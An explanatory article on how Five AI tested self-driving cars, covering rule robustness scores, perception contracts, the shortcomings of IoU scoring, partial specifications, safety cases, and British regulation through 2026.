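Robustness values help a search program find failures because, unlike pass/fail results, they show which of two passing runs came closer to failing. In the first run of the invented example, the score for keeping 2 m was +1. If the other car cuts in 1 m closer, the score falls to 0. If the closing speed rises by 1 m/s instead, it falls to about −1.7, which is a failure. A search program can try small changes like these, identify the one that lowers the score most, and continue in that direction. Whiteside compared this to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments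 that trains neural networks.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there is none. Whiteside pointed out that a car that is safe at 5 m/s and at 6 m/s may still fail at 5.5 m/s, because the perception system or the planner might do something odd at that speed.

The failures that it does find may not matter either. A failure on a real road is relevant because it happened, but one in simulation may depend on a combination of traffic and sunlight that would almost never occur, or on a situation that no driver could have escaped. Five therefore needed estimates of how likely each situation was, and a standard for which failures to accept. Koopman and colleagues write that directed searches are good at finding defects but poor at estimating how often a car will fail, while random sampling from realistic traffic gives an estimate but includes few dangerous cases. Simulation can find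 faults that road testing would miss, but a claim about crashes per mile still needs good data on real traffic.

### Checking the rules against people

Even a rule that a program applies perfectly can be wrong. For a few manoeuvres, Five could borrow from United Nations vehicle regulations, which limit how hard a lane change may force another driver to brake. For the rest, it compared its rules with real driving.

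Five's test cars recorded the vehicles around them, so the company could run its rules on other people's driving. Engineers could check whether a rule applied in the situations where a person thought it should. They also looked for cases where the rule didn't apply but drivers behaved as if it did. Whiteside said human drivers broke the rules quite often. The drivers may have been careless or the rule may have been too strict, and engineers can't tell which from the recordings alone. He called this a "big data challenge" and said Five didn't have all the answers.

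The recordings also improved the simulated drivers. When a car edges out of a side road, its driver and an approaching driver watch each other, and each may slow down, creep forward or stop. A simulator whose drivers never hesitate would leave out such situations, however many tests it ran.

Five also consulted forensic crash investigators, who work out what caused a collision and who was to blame. A formal rule has an exact boundary between safe and unsafe, so Whiteside's team could generate examples close to it and ask the investigators whether they agreed, without asking them to read temporal logic. The team sometimes adjusted the rule afterwards. In the cut-in example, an investigator might see one case with a smallest gap of 1.9 m and another with 2.1 m, and object that both are dangerous at motorway speed.

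### The digital highway code

Whiteside hoped that with enough data, and cooperation between companies and regulators, someone could eventually write a "digital highway code" in STL. He expected a few problems along the way.

The existing Highway Code was written for people. Hawasly and colleagues quote Rule 163, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A person understands that, but a program needs a distance or a time. The Code also differs in places from what drivers do. On a narrow British road lined with parked cars, one driver often flashes their headlights to let another through, and Whiteside noted that the Code doesn't allow this.

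Five AI had promoted the idea for some years. Koopman and colleagues called for a public, complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions, including exceptions such as when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction and what to do when traffic lights fail. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, considered the proposal in a consultation that ran until February 2019. According to Out-Law News' *Driverless cars*, they thought such a code might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce".

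In their final report, published in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission went further. They concluded that precise rules cannot cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, and recommended a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to automated cars. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, disagreed and offered its own formal safety model as a basis for a code. Koopman and colleagues had already found formal models of this kind insufficient. They wrote that with a child playing near parked cars, such a model would limit a car to 10–15 mph where people safely drive at 20–25.

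The Law Commissions' objection is convincing against a code that tries to cover everything, but less so against a partial one, such as Five's rules for motorways. The Highway Code was also becoming more exact. Draft changes of December 2021 gave minimum distances for passing cyclists, generally 1.5 m at lower speeds, which would be easy to write in STL.

Since then, the British government has mostly used prose to set out how self-driving cars should behave. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which will help them decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. After taking evidence in the summer of 2025, the Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026. It has ten principles, such as behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. The first is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, but developers still have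 to interpret phrases like "as soon as you can" themselves.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. One reason, similar to Whiteside's argument about mileage, is that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It proposes to judge cars by their behaviour instead, and two government agencies have adapted the framework used by driving examiners to do this.

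The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect. In a companion summary of the 2025 evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

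One part of British road law is becoming machine-readable. Local authorities set many speed limits, parking restrictions and road closures through traffic regulation orders, which have traditionally been paper documents. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* sets out a standard data format for them in England, and TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025) reported that a public trial of the service was under way by December 2025. The regulations that would make the format compulsory had not yet gone before Parliament in late September 2026, according to *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026) by AppyWay, which sells digitisation services to councils. A car could use this data to look up the speed limit on a street, but its developers would still have to decide when it may cross the centre line to pass a parked van.

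## Five AI: checking neural networks and arguing that the whole car is safe

A planner can follow every driving rule and still hit a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. Whiteside called perception the harder problem in the second half of his 2022 Building Better Systems interview, *The Twists and Turns of Validating Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*.

The difficulty starts with the requirements. Engineers who program a braking system start from a written description of what it must do, but those who train a neural network to find cars start from a large set of images in which people have drawn a box around each car. They also choose a cost function, a formula that measures how far the network's boxes are from the hand-drawn ones, and training adjusts the network to reduce that difference. The requirement to find every car is only implicit in the images and the formula,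 so anything missing from the images is also missing from the requirement.

If all the images come from summer, for example, when people wear shorts and dresses, the network may be much worse at detecting pedestrians in winter, when they wear hats and scarves and the light is poorer. Five AI had a similar problem with its cars. At one time of year, the low British sun caused lens flares that looked like traffic lights and appeared at about the right height. The cars had maps and other sources of information to check against, but the engineers hadn't anticipated the problem when they collected their data.

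### The perception contract

Whiteside assumed that perception would never be perfect. In the first half of the Building Better Systems interview, he pointed out that human drivers misjudge distances too, and keep further back until they are sure. A planner can do the same if it has a limit on perception errors, which a perception contract provides. In his example, the reported distance to a vehicle less than 20 m ahead may be wrong by up to 1 m, or by up to 10 m in rain.

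Suppose the car must keep a real gap of at least 2 m. In dry weather the planner should keep a reported gap of at least 3 m, because the real one could be 1 m smaller. In rain it needs 12 m. If g is the gap required and e is the largest error that the contract allows, then

reported gap ≥ g + e  guarantees that  real gap ≥ g.

The contract splits the safety problem into two tasks. Engineers must show that the planner drives safely whenever the errors stay within the limits, and that the perception system keeps the errors within those limits. For the first task, *Performance Testing for Robotic Systems* (Redford and Sadeghi, 2022), a Five AI patent application, describes a statistical model that takes the true scene and produces a probability distribution for what perception might report. The second task is harder because, even if every error so far has been under 1 m, the team may not have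 met the situation that produces a larger one.

The limits are a compromise, because tight limits may be impossible to meet and loose ones can make the car too cautious. A car that needs a reported gap of 12 m, for example, can hardly join a queue at a junction. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes working backwards from a safety requirement for the whole system to the weakest condition on perception that still lets the controller meet it. A stricter contract would demand more accuracy than safety needs. According to the paper, this calculation is feasible only with suitable simplifications of the system. Contracts of this kind have become a research topic in their own right, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites several papers on them.

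A wider margin can't compensate for every error. If the perception system misses a car altogether, there is no reported gap to widen. Whiteside also mentioned "ghost" objects that don't exist, vehicles reported at the wrong angle and pedestrians classified as buses. A useful contract needs separate terms for these errors.

### Why a standard accuracy score is not enough

Researchers usually score a detection by intersection over union, which is the area the reported box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Many count a detection as correct if the score is at least 50%. Whiteside considered this too coarse for driving.

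Suppose a car is 4 m long, seen from above, and the detector reports a box of the right size but 1.33 m too far forward. The two boxes share 2.67 m of length and together cover 5.33 m, so the score is 50% and the detection passes. But it breaks a 1 m contract, with a robustness value of 1 − 1.33 = −0.33.

For a box of the right size on an object of length L, a shift of d along the object gives a score of (L − d) ÷ (L + d). The same threshold therefore allows very different errors for different objects:

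| Object | Length | Largest shift that passes at 50% | Score for a 1 m shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.17 m | 0% |
| Car | 4 m | 1.33 m | 60% |
| Bus | 12 m | 4 m | 85% |

A stricter threshold would not solve this. At 70%, the car's box could be at most 0.71 m out, but the bus's could still be more than 2 m out. The score is also the same whether the box is too near or too far away, even though a box that is too far away may cause the planner to brake too late.

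Five AI instead wrote its requirements for perception in signal temporal logic, the same language it used for driving rules. The allowed error could depend on the object's distance, its type, its lane and the car's own speed. At 30 mph, a poor estimate of the size of a car 100 m away does little harm, because there is time to get a better view, but the same error at 20 m matters. Other requirements covered behaviour over time. For example, the system must not lose track of an object it has already identified.

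### Partial specifications

Whiteside called these requirements "partial specifications", a term he credited to researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki developed the idea. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and that a training set cannot replace a specification because it covers only a finite number of cases.

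A partial specification constrains every case without fixing every answer. In their notation, a function F meets the specification if, for every input I,

I satisfies the precondition  ⇒  (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition.

One of their examples is that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. This rules out some mistakes, but it isn't enough to identify a pedestrian, since a dog is also under 8 feet. Another is that moving a person sideways in an image must not change the classification. Whiteside's contract is similar in that it accepts any reported distance within 1 m of the true one.

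Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a specification helps. They assessed the methods in ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars, and weighted each one by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the testing methods are usable, even for software that people can interpret. With one, 97% of the testing methods are usable even if nobody can interpret the software, but only 26% of the verification methods are, because many of those involve reading the design. Salay and Czarnecki assumed a complete specification, so a partial one would make fewer methods usable.

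A car can check some partial specifications as it drives, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height. It can't check the 1 m contract while driving because it doesn't have the true distance. To find breaches of that contract, engineers need a more accurate reference than the car's own perception system.

### Finding failures before they cause crashes

The traditional way to find perception failures relies on the safety driver, who reports it or takes over when the car does something unexpected, and engineers then examine the recording. This finds important failures, but Whiteside estimated that 99% of perception failures don't affect the car's driving. The object may be too far away, or the error may last only a moment. In a fleet that drives millions of miles, the same error could recur in a slightly different situation and cause a crash. People could instead label every recording by hand,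 which is precise but very expensive.

Whiteside's research aimed for something in between. After a drive, larger networks can process the recording without having to run in real time, using later images as well as earlier ones. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the later images can help establish where the person was when only a shoulder was visible. The results are accurate enough to serve as approximate labels, and differences between them and the car's original output indicate possible failures. IPqwery's *Five AI Limited*, a listing of the company's patents, includes an application by his colleague Robert Chandler that describes a related approach. It fits a 3D model of an object to recordings from several sensors over time, adjusting the object's shape and positions to match the data as closely as possible.

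However, if the larger network was trained on the same summer images as the one in the car, both may miss the person in a winter coat, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

Another of Whiteside's methods needs no labels. Engineers make small changes to an image, such as turning up to 10% of its pixels black or white at random, and run the network again. The box around a vehicle usually hardly moves, but for some objects, such as dark vans against a dark background or pedestrians leaning on a pole, the box changes shape or disappears. The original detection may have been correct, but engineers can use its fragility to decide where to look for failures.

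They then have to work out what makes the object difficult. Adding the failed image to the training set will probably fix the network's error on that image, but Whiteside wanted to fix the general weakness, such as trouble with dark objects on dark backgrounds. He also proposed keeping a collection of past failures and testing each new version of the network on it.

He regarded perception failures as "leading indicators", early warnings of crashes that are too rare to measure directly. If his figure of 99% is about right, there are roughly a hundred perception failures for each one that affects the driving, which gives engineers far more to study. But the count can be misleading, because a new version of the network might halve the number of errors on distant parked cars without making the car any safer.

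Several of his colleagues worked on telling harmful perception errors from harmless ones. In *Perception Testing*, Gaffney, Meister and Barreto run a decision-making program on the true version of a drive and on a version with perception errors, then compare the decisions. Errors matter less if they never change a decision to brake or pull out. The US patent examiner found no earlier work with this exact comparison but still rejected the application in February 2026 as an abstract idea, according to IP Author's *Perception Testing* (2026). In another application, which IPqwery lists, Sadeghi, Mueller, Lord and Redford search for errors that look minor on a standard perception score but cause the planner to break a safety rule.

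### Can a network's own confidence help?

Detection networks normally give each box a score between 0 and 1, and ideally low scores would mark the likely mistakes. Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*, developed a method at Five AI that relies on this. It treats each score as the probability that the object is real, and uses the scores to generate several possible versions of the truth.

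Suppose a network gives a car a score of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.4. The perception system reports only objects that score at least 0.5, so it reports the car and leaves out the pedestrian. In ten random versions of the truth, the pedestrian will be present in about four, and the system will have missed a person in each. The car will be absent in about one, where reporting it is a false detection. The expected number of errors is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Engineers can also estimate only certain errors, such as how many large objects the system has probably missed, and rank thousands of unlabelled images by that number.

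Ayers and colleagues tested the method with four detectors on two public image sets, using nine such questions. It found difficult images better than two standard measures of uncertainty did, often by a wide margin. They used the same 50% overlap threshold that Whiteside criticised to decide whether a box matched an object, so the results don't show how well the method would find breaches of a 1 m contract.

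They acknowledge that it fails when a detector gives a high score to a mistake, but expect this to be uncommon because modern detectors are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Whiteside was more doubtful. He described another technique, which switches off random parts of a network and repeats the detection many times to see how much the result varies. He said that it is slow and that research had shown the uncertainties networks produce can be "utterly meaningless".

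His caution seems right for safety purposes. Calibration is an average, so a detector that is well calibrated over a whole year could still give high scores to lens flares for two weeks in winter. If the network produces no box for an object, there is no score, so the method of Ayers and colleagues can't reveal the missed object. Confidence scores are useful for choosing which images to examine first, but are weak evidence that a contract holds.

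### From the network to the whole car

Since no test can show that a network is always right, Whiteside argued that the car must be safe even when the network is wrong. He drew on the safety cases and barriers he had worked with in aviation, where no single failure should be able to cause an accident. A self-driving car should have several types of sensor, so that lidar or radar can detect an obstacle that the camera misses. It should also have monitors, which are programs that check whether the network's output is plausible, for example whether a supposed car has the proportions of a car and moves at a reasonable speed. The safety case then has to show that these safeguards are enough to make the whole car safe.

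Whiteside described two tests for "enough", which he credited to NASA. The system must reach a minimum tolerable level of safety, and it must also be as safe as reasonably practicable. A car that crashes too often fails the first test, even if its makers have added every safeguard they can. Under the second, makers must add a cheap and effective monitor even if the car already meets the minimum. Simon Burton, writing as Bosch's director of vehicle systems safety, also called for a structured argument based on what is reasonably practicable.

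Sensors and monitors can fail together, however, which undermines the argument from several safeguards. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss the same person about once in a million times. Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses occur in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving. In rain, each then misses about one pedestrian in 20, and both miss the same one about once in 400 times. Over all weathers, the rate of double misses is about one in 40,000, or 25 times the original estimate. (These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any shared cause.)

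Software can also be a shared cause of failure. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that duplicate sensors don't remove the need to trust the perception software that interprets their data. Salay and Czarnecki note that a monitor's plausibility checks can only catch violations of the partial specification they are based on. A check on the shape and speed of reported cars would accept a nonexistent car with a realistic shape and speed, and couldn't detect that a real car was missing.

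*Certified Control* suggests giving the monitor its own, simpler perception system, so that it doesn't depend on the main network. Salay and Czarnecki similarly propose that a conventional program could detect an object ahead, which is enough to avoid hitting it, while the network determines whether it is a pedestrian. They also recommend that a car with more than one network use different types of model and different training data for them.

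This deals well with shared software faults but helps less with rain or fog, which can affect every sensor at once. In those conditions the car has to slow down, as Whiteside's wet-weather contract implies, or stop. Developers also need evidence of how often sensors fail together. Koopman and colleagues list combined sensor failures among the things to look for in road testing.

### StreetWise and later guidance

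*StreetWise* (2019) is a short public version of the safety case for Five AI's London trial. The British transport research company TRL wrote it with Five AI's support. The safety case aims to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", a common British standard close to the second of Whiteside's tests. Several types of sensor provide redundancy, and the speed limit is 30 mph or lower along the whole route. The team checked each software update in simulation and then on a test track before using it on the road.

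The main safeguard, though, was the safety driver, described in the document as the "primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving. A test engineer in the passenger seat watched the system and told the driver to take over if something went wrong. The public version contains no argument that the neural networks were accurate enough, although the full version may contain one. The trial depended much less on such an argument than a driverless service would, because an attentive driver was at the wheel.

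Two guides from the University of York set out what a safety case for a driverless car should include. AMLAS, published in 2021, covers machine-learning components. Under AMLAS, developers turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the network and its training data, then show that the trained network meets them. This resembles Whiteside's approach of deciding what the planner needs before judging perception.

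SACE, which the University of York has updated to version 1.1, covers the whole autonomous system. One stage deals with dangerous failures and how to mitigate them. Another deals with conditions the developers didn't plan for. The developers must show that the system can recognise when it is leaving its normal conditions and that it has a strategy for minimising risk outside them. In the interview, Whiteside had raised the related problem of how a car that detects a fault in traffic can keep operating safely. He called this "a whole different ballgame" and didn't offer a solution.

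The car industry also has its own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 for systems that use AI, and it too calls for a reasoned argument supported by evidence. None of the three documents sets a universal limit such as 1 m, since the right limit depends on the car, its planner and where it drives.

Five helped to bring this approach into British policy. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA wrote the *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) with Five, TRL and the University of York for the Department for Transport. The report, which deals mainly with low-speed automated vehicles, recommends that developers submit a safety case to the regulator, because the technology was changing too quickly and methods of assurance varied too much for a fixed list of requirements.

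### Five AI after the Bosch purchase

Bosch, the German engineering company, bought Five AI in 2022. Five now leads work on cloud-based simulation for the Automated Driving Alliance, a partnership between Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. This work continues the testing business that Five chose after giving up its own fleet.

One of Five's current projects addresses a problem Whiteside described in 2022. Neural networks may react differently to artificial images than to real ones, so a perception system that passes in a simulator may still fail on the road. A 2026 press release from Zenzic, an organisation that promotes automated transport in Britain, announced government funding for Five to build a more realistic simulator in Cambridge. The simulator will turn photographs of real roads into 3D scenes and use generative AI to vary the weather and lighting. If the generated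 images are realistic enough, engineers could test a network on the same junction in summer and winter without waiting for the seasons to change.

The clearest record of Whiteside's own work from the year of the purchase is in patents. IPqwery lists him as an inventor on three applications filed in June and November 2022:

- A display that plots a car's score for each driving rule over time. Moving a marker along the plot shows the traffic at that moment. The US patent office granted this patent in January 2026.
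- A method of generating varied road layouts for simulation, with Monal Narasimhamurthy.
- A method of scoring the risk of a simulated failure from its severity and the likelihood of the situation, with Marco Ferri.

The third addresses how to decide which simulated failures matter. All three concern planning and simulation, while the perception patents described above name his colleagues. The listing gives no job titles, and a patent can be granted years after the work behind it, so these records don't establish what post he held under Bosch or how long he stayed.
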